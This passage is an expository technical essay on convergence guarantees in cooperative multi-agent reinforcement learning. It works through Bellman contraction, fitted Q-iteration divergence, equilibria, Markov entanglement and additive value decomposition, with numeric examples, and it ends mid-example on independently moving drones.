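# Convergence guarantees in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: the structural assumptions behind them and what is lost when they fail

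## Teams of learning agents and what a convergence guarantee says

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to increase a reward they all share. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives traffic signals, self-driving vehicles and the interacting parts of a factory as examples. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that the learning process, if it runs long enough, will reach a particular kind of outcome, such as a fixed set of values or a joint way of behaving whose quality is known. Many such theorems exist for teams, but nearly all of them assume something about the structure of the problem and don't apply to systems that lack it.

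### The basic model

The standard model extends the Markov decision process, the usual description of one agent acting over time, to several agents. At each step the world is in some state s, and each of n agents picks an action from its own list. Together these actions form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The state and joint action determine a reward r(s, a), which is a single number for the whole team, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example, the effective horizon because it indicates how many steps ahead still matter.

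A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is decentralised when every agent draws its own action independently, so that the probability of a joint action is a product, π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s). The value of a state under π is the team's expected discounted reward from that state onward. The joint action-value function, Q_tot(s, a), is the expected discounted team reward from taking joint action a in state s and following π afterwards. Most of the theory concerns Q_tot, because a team that has the right Q_tot for the best policy needs no further planning and can take the joint action with the highest value in each state.

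The number of entries in a joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and an eleventh agent raises that to 48,828,125. With ten agents and only 1,000 states, the table holds nearly ten billion numbers, and a learner that works from experience has to visit the entries before it can estimate them. Ten separate tables, one per agent, would hold 50 numbers per state, or 50,000 in total. Structural assumptions are meant to justify learning with a number of entries close to that smaller total while keeping the guarantee that comes with the joint table.

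Without such assumptions, the two obvious approaches are to use a central learner that chooses for every player or independent learners that each treat their teammates as part of the environment. Sunehag and colleagues tried both on two-player maze tasks. The central learner often ended with one player active and the other "lazy", because the second player's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team reward. The independent learners faced an environment that kept changing as their teammates learned. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process when its teammates' policies are frozen but not when everyone learns at once, so the single-agent theorems don't apply in the latter case.

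### Why the values of a single decision-maker converge

Suppose that one controller chooses the whole joint action, sees the full state, and can afford the table. The team problem is then a single-agent problem with a very long list of actions, and its convergence theory is complete. The basic algorithm, value iteration, starts from any guess Q and applies the Bellman update to every entry:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

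The new entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states that might come next.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with one agent in a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The update for the middle cell is V(M) = 0.8 + 0.18 V(M), where 0.18 is the chance of a failed step times γ. Starting from 0, repeated updates give 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970, converging to 0.9756. Each update leaves 18% of the previous error.

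Errors shrink in this way in every such problem, though usually more slowly. Chen and colleagues give a short proof. When the update is applied to two value functions that differ by at most d in every entry, the reward terms are identical and cancel. The maxima of two lists whose entries differ by at most d also differ by at most d, and averaging over next states cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by γ then reduces the gap to at most γd. An update with this property is called a contraction. It leaves exactly one function unchanged, the optimal one, and after k updates the error is at most γ^k times the initial error.

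With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 10, so an initial guess of zero is off by at most 10. Chen and colleagues' bound on the number of updates is 1/(1 − γ) times the natural logarithm of initial error over target error, which gives 47 updates for a target error of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and the bound rises to 691 updates for the same target error.

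Forty-seven updates suffice for one agent or for ten, and the proof uses no assumption about how the agents interact. But each update takes more computation as agents are added, and with ten agents it must consider almost ten million joint actions per state. A team therefore needs structure to make the computation manageable rather than to make the algorithm converge. Each time structure is used to simplify the update, the open question is whether the update is still a contraction.

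### How fitting can destroy the contraction

Practical methods replace the table with a restricted class of functions, such as neural networks or sums of one value per agent. They repeatedly apply the Bellman update to the current function to get one-step targets, then use regression to pick the function in the class that comes closest to those targets on the data. This is fitted Q-iteration, and its regression step can undo what the update achieved. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, restate Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1996 result that repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data, exact regression, and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true value function.

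Two states are enough to show this. Both states lead to the second, and there are no rewards, so the true values are zero. The function class has one parameter, w, and gives the first state the value w and the second 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. The target in both states is γ · 2w. If the data cover the two states equally, least squares sets the new w to 1.2γ times the old. At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the error by 1.08, and after a hundred rounds it is about 2,200 times its initial size. If the data instead come only from the second state, where the process spends its time, the new w is γ times the old and the error shrinks to zero.

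Jiang and Xie trace the failure to two different measures of distance. The Bellman update shrinks the largest gap in any entry, while least squares never widens the average squared gap over the data. Neither property guarantees the other, so the combination need not shrink either gap. When the task is to evaluate one policy and the data follow that policy's long-run distribution, the Bellman update also shrinks the average squared gap, which is why the second version of the example converges.

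Another assumption that avoids the problem is Bellman completeness, which requires that the Bellman update of any function in the class also be in the class. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging a class that satisfies this condition can make it fail. The problem also arises in teams, where *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves that fitting Q_tot as a sum of individual values is in general no longer a contraction.

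### What a team can converge to

Convergence claims vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the iterates, the successive values or policies, stop changing. Even this can be hard to prove. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reviews results for Q-learning with linear value functions. Meyn showed in 2024 that, under a particular training policy, the iterates stay bounded and a solution exists, but left convergence and uniqueness open. Mehta and Meyn later constructed problems with several solutions.

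A stronger guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters brings a first-order improvement. Convergence to an equilibrium, a joint policy that no single agent can improve alone, is stronger still. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for deterministic policies in its setting, the stationary points of the team's expected reward are exactly the equilibria. The result does not cover regression losses, whose stationary points may not correspond to any equilibrium.

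The team optimum is the best joint policy, and an equilibrium can be much worse. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a one-step game. One agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 10 | −30 | −30 |
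| Row 1 | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| Row 2 | −30 | −30 | 1 |

All three outcomes on the diagonal are equilibria. In the bottom right corner the team earns 1. If one agent switches alone, the reward falls to −30, so neither switches, although the team would earn 10 if both moved to the top left. Equilibria in randomised policies can be worse. If each agent plays its three actions with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38, the expected reward is roughly −18.3 whichever action the other agent takes, so neither gains by changing. A theorem that guarantees only convergence to some equilibrium therefore allows the team to end up with either 10 or −18.3.

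*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies in which some agents choose actions based on the choices of others. The method converges to the team optimum if a coordination graph represents the team value exactly for every policy and the dependencies between agents' choices suitably match that graph. The graph's edges connect agents that share a term in the team value.

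Any of these end points can come with a tolerance, which means little unless we know what it measures. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common measure, the Nash gap, which is the largest gain any one agent could make by deviating alone. A joint policy with a Nash gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. In the game above, the outcome worth 1 has a Nash gap of zero but is 9 below the optimum. A policy guaranteed to be within 2 of the optimum would earn at least 8, so that guarantee is much better here despite its looser tolerance. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) gives an equilibrium guarantee for one global agent and many interchangeable local agents, bounding the number of samples that suffice for an approximate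 equilibrium.

### Samples, policies and optimisers

Convergence theorems with the same end point can differ in whether they are relevant to an actual training run. An asymptotic theorem describes the limit as the number of samples or updates goes to infinity while the numbers of states and actions stay fixed. A finite-sample theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues observe that the early analyses of Q-learning were mostly asymptotic and offer limited guidance when the space of states and actions is enormous, as it almost always is for a team.

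A guarantee of convergence in the limit does not bound the number of samples needed. Jiang and Xie give an example in which one estimates the value of a policy from data that another policy produced, by reweighting each recorded sequence of actions. The estimate is right in the limit, but the number of samples in the bound grows as C^H, where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. If a team explores uniformly at random and the policy of interest is deterministic, C is the number of joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, C^H is about 95 trillion after only two steps.

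Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than searching for a good one. In evaluation, the Bellman update is a plain average plus a reward. Search adds a maximum, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as the upper envelope of all the fixed-policy updates, with a kink wherever the best action changes. Both updates contract at the same rate when values are stored in a table. When values are limited to a restricted class of functions, evaluation can recover its contraction by using data from the policy itself, as in the two-state example, but search keeps changing the policy and with it the distribution the data should follow. A proof about evaluation therefore does not apply to an algorithm that also improves its policy.

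The last difference is that fitted Q-iteration, as theorists analyse it, finds the exact best member of the function class in every round, while real systems take small gradient steps from their current parameters. Ye and colleagues note that most analyses of multi-agent methods assume the optimiser solves its problem perfectly. In their three-by-three game, the gradient is zero at the two inferior diagonal outcomes, so a team that trains decentralised policies by gradient steps can stop there.

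### Who observes what, in training and afterwards

A team in which every agent sees the full state is modelled as a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP). If each agent receives only its own observations, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Agents in a Dec-POMDP generally need memory. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) defines their policies on the whole local history of actions and observations, and warns that policies based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than these. Finding the best joint policy is far harder in a Dec-POMDP than in an MMDP.

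*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Training may use everyone's information, including the global state and all agents' actions, but each trained agent acts on its own observations. In one common form, a central critic estimates values from the global state during training and is discarded afterwards. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term, and he applies it to any method that trains with information the agents lack during execution. Centralising both phases brings back the exponentially large action space, while centralising neither brings back the problem that each agent's learning target shifts as the others learn.

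Because of this split, a guarantee about the central values may not extend to the separate policies. Under full observation, Amato calls the step from a joint policy to individual ones trivial, since every agent looks up the same state in the same policy and plays its own part. Garrido-Merchán adds that this depends on the agents following the same joint policy, because the optimal value alone does not determine which optimum to play. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and passing is worth 10 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The central table has two best entries. Robots that carry copies of one finished policy will pass each other, but robots that each learn their own half may settle on different sides. With partial observation, the best joint action may also depend on facts that the agent who must act never sees.

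### The assumptions, and what to ask of a theorem

Four families of assumptions recur in the theorems showing that team learning can be tractable. With separable dynamics, the joint transition matrix is a weighted sum of products of single-agent transition matrices, with weights that add to 1. Approximate factorisation replaces the full model with smaller parts that each depend on few variables, which introduces some model error. The individual-global-max (IGM) condition requires that when each agent maximises its own value function, the resulting joint action maximises Q_tot. The exponential decay property requires that the influence of other agents on an agent's value shrink geometrically with their distance from it in a network.

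The scope of a convergence theorem in any family depends on five things: what converges, what it converges to, which algorithm is used, what data it learns from, and who observes what. What converges may be a mixture of policies rather than a single policy. One algorithm that Jiang and Xie describe returns a random mixture of all the policies it went through, with one drawn per episode, and a decentralised team could run this mixture only if its members shared the draw. Chen and colleagues distinguish three sources of data: a simulator that can sample any state and action on request, online interaction in which the learner has to reach informative states itself, and a fixed dataset that may not cover those states.

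Wang and colleagues prove that when fitted Q-iteration uses the full class of IGM value functions, the fitted Q_tot converges to the optimal value function from any start. The policies that the agents derive from their own values converge with it to the team optimum, the strongest end point on the scale. The algorithm solves every regression exactly, and Wang and colleagues list exploration and gradient-based optimisation among the things their framework leaves out. The data must come from a policy that gives every joint action a positive probability, and the theorem doesn't bound the number of samples needed. Under uniform exploration, ten agents with five actions each take a particular joint action about once in ten million visits to a state. Each agent's current observation must also be enough to identify the underlying state.

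A team of robots with obstructed cameras fails the last condition. A team that sees everything meets that condition, but if it trains by gradient descent, it fails the one on the algorithm. Ye and colleagues prove that for any gradient descent method with a complete value class, there are tasks and starting points from which training converges to a suboptimal policy.

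## Testing whether the dynamics separate

Writing the team's value function as a sum of one function per agent avoids the exponentially large joint table. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, study when such a sum is exact and how large its error can be otherwise. They hold the policy fixed and assume the team reward is also a sum of one reward per agent, r_A(s_A) + r_B(s_B) for two agents. The accuracy of the value sum then depends on how the joint state moves from one step to the next.

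### Separable dynamics and the additive value

Under a fixed policy, a team of two is a Markov chain with transition matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of each next pair of states given the current pair. The dynamics are separable if

P = x₁ A₁⊗B₁ + … + x_K A_K⊗B_K, with x₁ + … + x_K = 1.

Each A_j is a transition matrix for agent A alone, and each B_j is one for agent B alone. The product A_j⊗B_j describes the two agents moving independently. The weights may be negative. Chen and Peng call a matrix with no such representation "entangled", a term borrowed from quantum physics. The same definition applies to Q_tot if each agent's local state includes the action it has just chosen.

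Separability makes the value additive, for the following reason. Take any function f of A's state and compute its expected value one step ahead. Under A_j⊗B_j, B's movement has no effect on that expectation, because the probabilities of B's next states sum to 1 wherever B starts. Adding up the terms gives the expectation of f under the single matrix Ā = x₁A₁ + … + x_K A_K, which depends on s_A and not on s_B. Repeating the argument extends this to every later step. The discounted rewards that come from r_A therefore add up to a function of s_A alone, those from r_B to a function of s_B alone, and

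V(s_A, s_B) = V_A(s_A) + V_B(s_B), where V_A = r_A + γĀV_A and V_B = r_B + γB̄V_B.

Each local equation is an ordinary single-agent evaluation problem, so the contraction argument for one decision-maker applies to it without change.

The proof requires only that each agent's next-state probabilities depend on its own current state and not on its teammate's. For two agents this condition is equivalent to separability, and it is much easier to check than the existence of a weighted sum. To see why it implies separability, suppose it holds, and let Ā and B̄ be the agents' individual transition matrices. The product Ā⊗B̄ matches P's next-state probabilities for each agent, so it can differ from P only in how the two agents' movements correlate. Any such difference is a sum of corrections, each of which applies in one joint state, raises the probability of two combinations of next states by t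 and lowers that of two others by t. Each correction equals t(A₁ − A₂)⊗(B₁ − B₂), where A₁ and A₂ differ only in where they send A from that state, and B₁ and B₂ likewise for B. Multiplying out gives four products whose weights, t, −t, −t and t, add to zero, so the total weight stays at 1.

Some separable dynamics require negative weights. Suppose each agent's next state is a fair coin flip, and the two flips agree unless both agents are currently in state 1, in which case they differ. Shared randomness cannot produce this pattern, because any fixed pair of local rules matches it in at most three of the four joint states. But each agent's next state is a fair flip whatever the other does, so the dynamics are separable and the value is additive.

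With three or more agents, the individual condition is still enough to make the value additive, but writing the joint matrix as a sum of products over all the agents requires more. If agent C's state determines whether A and B flip together or in opposite directions, no sum of three-way products gives the joint matrix. The value is still additive as long as each agent's own flip remains fair.

### Correlated agents and agents that influence each other

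Chen and Peng illustrate separability with a shared coin that selects a pair of independent chains. Suppose two agents each have a state of 0 or 1. On heads, each independently changes state with probability 0.9, and on tails with probability 0.1. Both change state at the same step with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 if their changes were independent, so an observer would see a clear correlation.

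Suppose each agent earns 1 whenever its state is 1, with γ = 0.5. Averaged over the coin's two outcomes, an agent changes state with probability 0.5 from either state, so its local value is 1.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 0. The local values add up to the joint value, which is 3 when both agents are in state 1, 2 when only one is, and 1 when neither is. Correlation between the agents has no effect because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected value of each part.

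The coin in this example is flipped again at every step. If its outcome persisted, as weather or demand does, the current outcome would help predict an agent's next move, and the local values would need it as an extra input. *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals* (Zhang, 2022) studies problems of this type, including inventories at several locations where demand varies with the state of the market. The value remains additive under an outside signal that no agent can affect, as long as every local function can use that signal.

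The case is different when one agent's state affects another's. Suppose s_B never changes and s_A becomes s_A XOR s_B at each step, so A keeps its state if s_B = 0 and flips it if s_B = 1. The team earns 1 when s_A = 1, and γ = 0.5. From (1, 0) the team earns 1 at every step, so V(1, 0) = 2. From (0, 0) it earns nothing, so V(0, 0) = 0. When s_B = 1, it earns 1 every other step, so V(1, 1) = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 and V(0, 1) = 0.67.

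If V is a sum of local functions, V(1, 0) + V(0, 1) must equal V(0, 0) + V(1, 1), because both sides contain the same four local terms. Here the left side is 2.67 and the right side is 1.33. The best approximation by such a sum is off by 1/3 at each of the four values. It assigns 1.67 when s_A = 1 and 0.33 when s_A = 0, regardless of s_B.

These agents' movements are less correlated than those of the pair with the coin, because B never moves. Using a correlation matrix of logged movements to find the difficult system would therefore give the wrong answer. The relevant comparison is between one agent's next states in cases where its own state is the same but its teammate's differs.

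### Whether an additive value implies separable dynamics

In the abstract of their paper, Chen and Peng state that a Markov decision process permits value decomposition "if and only if" its transition matrix is not entangled. The "only if" half appears to have a simple counterexample. Let two agents swap states at every step, so that (a, b) becomes (b, a). The team's value is

V(a, b) = [r_A(a) + γr_B(a)]/(1 − γ²) + [r_B(b) + γr_A(b)]/(1 − γ²),

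which is a function of a plus a function of b for any local rewards. But A's next state is whatever B's state was, so the dynamics fail the individual condition and no weighted sum of products can represent them.

The theorem excludes this case because Chen and Peng require the decomposition to hold for every choice of rewards, with each local value depending only on that agent's own reward. In the swap, B's local value depends on A's reward through the term γr_A(b). If γ = 0.5 and the only reward is 1 for A in state 1, the value is 1.33a + 0.67b, so B's part is 0.67 in state 1 even though B earns nothing. An appendix to the paper contains an entangled matrix of the same kind, whose value is additive because one agent's part depends on the other's reward.

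Chen and Peng also assume that the chain is unichain, meaning that it settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. The pure swap violates this too, since a chain that starts in (0, 0) or (1, 1) stays there. This violation is easy to repair, so the condition that matters is the one about own rewards. If each agent resets to a random state with probability 0.1 after swapping, the chain becomes unichain while the value remains additive and the matrix entangled.

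Given that condition, the "only if" half follows from setting r_B to zero. For every r_A, the value must then be a function of s_A alone, up to a constant. Different rewards give different values, and functions of s_A form a space of finite dimension, so every function f of s_A is the value for some r_A. The Bellman equation gives γPf = f − r_A, and both terms on the right depend only on s_A. The expected next value of any function of s_A therefore depends only on s_A, which is the individual condition.

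A weaker test is enough if the value only has to be additive and it doesn't matter which agent's reward ends up in which local function. The expected next value of any function of one agent's state must be a sum of local functions, which can include functions of other agents' states. The swap passes this test. So does an agent that enters state 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.1s_B, provided B's movement also passes. XOR fails because the effect of s_B on A reverses with s_A. This is the relevant test for additive mixing, which trains local functions on the team reward without tying them to individual rewards, so a finding of entanglement does not by itself rule out a good additive fit.

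### Measuring entanglement and bounding the error

Few real systems will pass an exact test, so Chen and Peng define Markov entanglement as the distance from the transition matrix to the nearest separable one. They prove a bound on the decomposition error for each distance they use. The basic argument can be stated using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

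Choose for agent i a local transition matrix P_i that approximates its movement, and let E_i be the largest total variation distance, over all joint states, between the agent's true next-state distribution and the one P_i gives. Solve the local problem with P_i to get V_i. Replacing the true distribution with P_i changes the expected next value of V_i by at most E_i times the range of V_i, which is its maximum minus its minimum. Discounting and adding up this discrepancy over all later steps gives

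error ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × Σ_i E_i × range(V_i) ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × Σ_i E_i R_i,

where R_i is the range of agent i's reward. In the XOR example, the best P_A moves A to either state with probability 0.5, so E_A = 0.5. The resulting V_A is 1.5 or 0.5, and the first bound gives 0.5, which is exactly the largest error. The second gives 1.

The second bound doesn't require solving the local problems, but it loosens quickly as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.9, its factor is 90. Local values then range over at most 10R_i, so guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that range requires E_i below about 0.011. At γ = 0.99, the same relative accuracy requires E_i below about 0.001.

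One can also measure the distance on the joint next state of the whole team, which is at least as large as the distance for any single agent and may be far larger with many agents. For example, one agent might hold a switch that affects 100 others, each of which moves independently with probability 0.5 when the switch is off and 0.6 when it is on. A local matrix that uses 0.55 is off by only 0.05 for each agent. However, the mean number of agents that move is 50 or 60 depending on the switch, and the two joint distributions are 0.68 apart in total variation, so any separable matrix must be at least 0.34 away from one of them. A bound that applies this joint distance to every agent would be almost seven times larger than one that uses the individual distances.

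A third option is to average the distance over joint states, weighting each by how often the team visits it in the long run. The same formula then bounds the average error rather than the largest, because policy evaluation is a contraction in the average weighted by the policy's own long-run distribution. The unichain assumption ensures that there is only one such distribution. However, the average error can be small even when the error in a rare state is large, such as an average of 0.01 with an error of 10 in a state that the team visits once in a thousand steps.

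An example with two robots and one charger shows how far apart these numbers can be. A robot that charges ends the step with a high battery. Without charging, a low battery stays low and a high battery stays high with probability 0.5. Each robot earns 1 per step while its battery is high, and γ = 0.9. The policy gives the charger to the robot with the lower battery, or to one chosen by coin flip when the levels are equal. The exact team values are 15.5 with both robots high, 14.5 with one high and 13.05 with both low.

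A low robot charges with probability 1 if its teammate is high, but with probability 0.5 if its teammate is low. The single probability closest to both is 0.75, so E_i = 0.25. Using the closest local matrix for each robot gives values of 13.9, 13.0 and 12.1, and the largest error is about 1.6. The error bound based on the range of V_i is about 4. The bound based on the rewards is 45, which is useless because the values can't exceed 20.

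Fitting the local matrix to the states the team visits changes the result again. Under this policy, the robots are never both low after the first step. The fitted local values add up to 15.4 when both robots are high and 14.6 when one is high, each within 0.12 of the true value. When both are low, they add up to 13.8, which is off by 0.8. The sum is accurate to within 1% in the states the team visits after the first step, even though the worst-case bound did not guarantee any accuracy.

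### Estimating entanglement from data

Chen and Peng show that entanglement can be estimated efficiently, and they propose the estimate as a practical indicator of how well a decomposition will work. The averaged distance suits this purpose because it does not require listing all joint states. One can run the policy, record the joint states that occur, and compute each agent's next-state distribution at each. For each local state, one then finds the single distribution with the smallest average distance from those computed. This is a small linear programme, and when an agent has only two possible next states, the solution is the median probability.

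The calculation needs next-state probabilities, which are available from a simulator or from known local dynamics combined with the policy. Observed next states can't replace them. For example, if an agent chooses between two next states by flipping a fair coin and ignores everyone else, each observation shows only one of those states and is at a distance of 0.5 from the true distribution. Treating observations as probabilities would therefore make the agents look strongly entangled when they are not. In a large team, more data doesn't fix this, because most joint states occur at most once.

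With logged data alone, one can group joint states by a summary of the other agents, such as the number nearby, and compare an agent's next-state frequencies across groups. Averaging distributions within a group can only bring them closer to the best single distribution, so the grouped distance is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the averaged entanglement. A large difference shows that the agents influence one another, but a small one may mean that the summary omitted relevant information about the other agents. For example, if A's movement depends on whether exactly one of two teammates is active, grouping by either teammate separately may show no difference.

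Sampling error is also large relative to the accuracy that long horizons require. With n visits to a local state within a group, the standard error of an estimated probability can be as large as 0.5/√n. At 2,500 visits this maximum is 0.01, nearly the whole tolerance of 0.011 calculated above for γ = 0.9.

### Index policies and large teams

The robots' charging rule is a small example of an index policy. Such a policy assigns every local state a priority number and, at each step, activates the agents with the highest priorities until it runs out of capacity. Its standard setting is the restless bandit problem, which has N agents, called arms, of which at most b may be active at once. Given whether it is active or passive, each arm earns rewards and changes state independently of the others. The problem is called restless because passive arms may change state too. Adelman and Mersereau (2008)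 trace it to Whittle's 1988 work in the *Electronic Companion* to "Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs".

All of the entanglement comes from the limit on active arms. Whether an arm is active depends on how many others have a higher priority, so its transitions depend on the states of arms it has no direct connection with. Chen and Peng prove that, under certain conditions on the system, the decomposition error of index policies still grows no faster than a constant times √N.

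The √N scaling comes from averaging. In a large population that has settled into a steady pattern, the fraction of arms in each local state stays close to a fixed number, with fluctuations of order 1/√N. Arms with clearly high priority are then almost always active, and those with clearly low priority almost never are. Activation is substantially uncertain only for arms at the cut-off. Suppose that of 100 arms, typically 45 to 55 are at the cut-off, competing for 25 places. Each is active with a probability between 0.45 and 0.56. With 10,000 arms, typically 4,950 to 5,050 compete for 2,500 places, and the probability stays between 0.495 and 0.505. The influence of the other arms on any one arm is therefore ten times smaller, but there are a hundred times as many arms, so the total influence is ten times larger, which is √N growth.

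If the total value grows in proportion to N, the relative error falls as 1/√N. This argument depends on the population settling into a steady pattern. If the population kept oscillating between two patterns, each arm would face two different sets of probabilities however large N became, and the error could grow in proportion to N. Even an O(√N) error in the total can be too large when the values are used to choose actions, because changing one arm's action typically changes the total by an amount that does not grow with N. With 10,000 arms and a constant of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 10, which may exceed the difference in value between two actions. Much of the error may cancel when the actions are compared, but a bound on the total does not guarantee that.

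### Replacing a shared constraint with a price

Operations researchers used additive values for such problems long before this work. In *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2008), Adelman and Mersereau study subproblems that are independent except for constraints on their joint actions. A typical constraint is D₁(s₁, a₁) + … + D_N(s_N, a_N) ≤ b, where D_i is the amount of a shared resource that subproblem i uses.

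Lagrangian decomposition replaces the resource constraint with a penalty λ ≥ 0 per unit used. It adds λb to the reward in each period and subtracts λD_i for the resource that each subproblem i uses. Nothing then links the actions, and Adelman and Mersereau show that the optimal value of this relaxed problem is λb/(1 − γ) plus a sum of single-agent optimal values. Any policy that satisfies the original constraint has at least as high a value in the relaxed problem, because it uses at most b units. The relaxed problem's optimal value is therefore an upper bound on the true optimum, and one chooses λ to minimise it. A second approach uses a linear programme to find the best additive upper bound directly. This bound is at least as tight for the initial state, but the programme is usually much harder to solve.

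Adelman and Mersereau give an example with two subproblems and a discount factor of zero, so only the first reward counts. The Lagrangian bound is 1.24 and the linear programming bound is 1. Checking the four joint states by hand gives a true optimum of 0.9. In the most likely state, which has probability 0.7, each subproblem could earn 1, but together they would need 1.6 units of the resource and only 1 is available. The Lagrangian relaxation limits only expected use, so overuse in one state can be offset by underuse in another, whereas the real constraint applies in every state.

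According to Zhang, their paper shows that the gap between the two upper bounds can grow linearly with the number of subproblems. The tighter bound is never below the true optimum, so the Lagrangian error can grow at least as fast. In that sense, Lagrangian decomposition can err arbitrarily, as the paper is sometimes taken to show. For example, a thousand copies of the pair above, each with its own constraint, have a true optimum of 900 and a Lagrangian bound of 1,240. The absolute error is a thousand times that of one pair, but the relative error is still 38%.

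Zhang finds that the gap between the bounds is much smaller in many common problems. It stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of subproblems if rewards are bounded and the constraints meet some broad conditions. The gap is zero if the constraints don't depend on the subproblems' states and have a unimodular structure, a property of the coefficients that ensures the associated linear programmes have whole-number solutions. Generalised restless bandits and online matching are among the problems that qualify. Adelman and Mersereau had already proved that the bounds coincide for restless bandits when one arm may be active and the price is positive.

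Two upper bounds can agree and still both exceed the true optimum. Suppose each of N arms is ready with probability 0.5, at most half of the arms can be active, and activating a ready arm earns 1. For the first step alone, the Lagrangian bound is N/2, because the expected number of ready arms equals the capacity. The true optimum is lower because sometimes too few arms are ready. It is 0.75 against a bound of 1 with two arms, about 48 against 50 with 100 arms, and about 4,980 against 5,000 with 10,000 arms. The error again grows as √N and shrinks as a share of the total, but here it is an error in the optimal value rather than in the value of a fixed policy.

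### Dispatching drivers, and policies that change

Chen and Peng cite order dispatch at the ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft as one use of additive values. The general method assigns a value to each driver's location and time, treats the fleet's value as the sum over drivers, and uses these values to match drivers with riders. Suppose a driver's current position is worth 15 in future earnings and the discount is 0.9. A trip that pays 12 and ends in a place worth 20 scores 12 + 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 15. A trip that pays 15 but ends in a place worth 8 scores 7.2. The dispatcher computes this score for every feasible driver-rider pair and picks the set of matches with the highest total.

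Drivers are entangled because each rider can go to only one of them, so a driver's chance of a trip depends on who else is near. In a large fleet the number of nearby drivers may be fairly predictable, which favours the decomposition for the same reason as with index policies. But a driver competes only with others in the same district, so if a district has ten drivers, the fluctuations are as large as in a fleet of ten.

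Chen and Peng's theorems cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy, so they don't guarantee that a policy improved using the resulting values will be as easy to decompose. If a dispatcher learns that one district is valuable and sends many drivers there, each driver's prospects in that district change, and the values estimated under the old policy no longer describe them.

For an optimal value to be additive, more conditions have to hold. *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) proves that the optimal value is a sum over subteams when the subteams' transitions form a product, each subteam can choose its actions freely, and no reward term involves two subteams. The maximum over joint actions is then the sum of the separate maxima. A shared constraint on actions removes this guarantee, because one subteam's best action may rule out another's.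 Product transitions are a stronger condition than necessary, since the maxima would still separate if the subteams' transitions depended on a shared coin flipped anew at each time step, as long as each subteam's expected next value depended only on its own state and action.

The robots with one charger have such a constraint, and improving their policy creates entanglement. If a coin flip always decides who charges, each robot's next battery level depends only on its own level and the coin, so the dynamics are separable and the value of that policy is exactly additive. When one robot is low and the other high, the expected number of robots high after the next step is 1.25 if the coin decides and 1.5 if the low robot charges. Switching to charging the low robot raises the entanglement from zero to 0.25 for each robot. An estimate made under the exploratory policy would not have detected this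 increase, so the measurement has to be repeated as the policy changes, most importantly on the policy that the team will finally use.

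## When agents move independently but share a reward

The additive value in the previous section depended on the team reward being a sum of individual rewards, as well as on separable dynamics. Many teams satisfy only the second condition. Survey drones may fly without affecting one another, for example, while a second photograph of the same site is worth nothing. Transitions are independent when each agent's next state depends only on its own state, its own action and its own random noise, so that

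P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × Pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ).

This is a property of the environment rather than of a policy. Unlike Markov entanglement, it doesn't need measuring again whenever the policy changes.

### Two drones and two sites

Suppose two drones each hover at one of two sites, and a site pays 1 per step if at least one drone is there. The team earns 2 when the drones are apart and 1 when they are together. Each drone switches sites with probability p at every step, whatever the other does. If x and y are the drones' positions, coded as +1 and −1, the reward is 1.5 − 0.5xy. The expected value of xy shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)² per step, so

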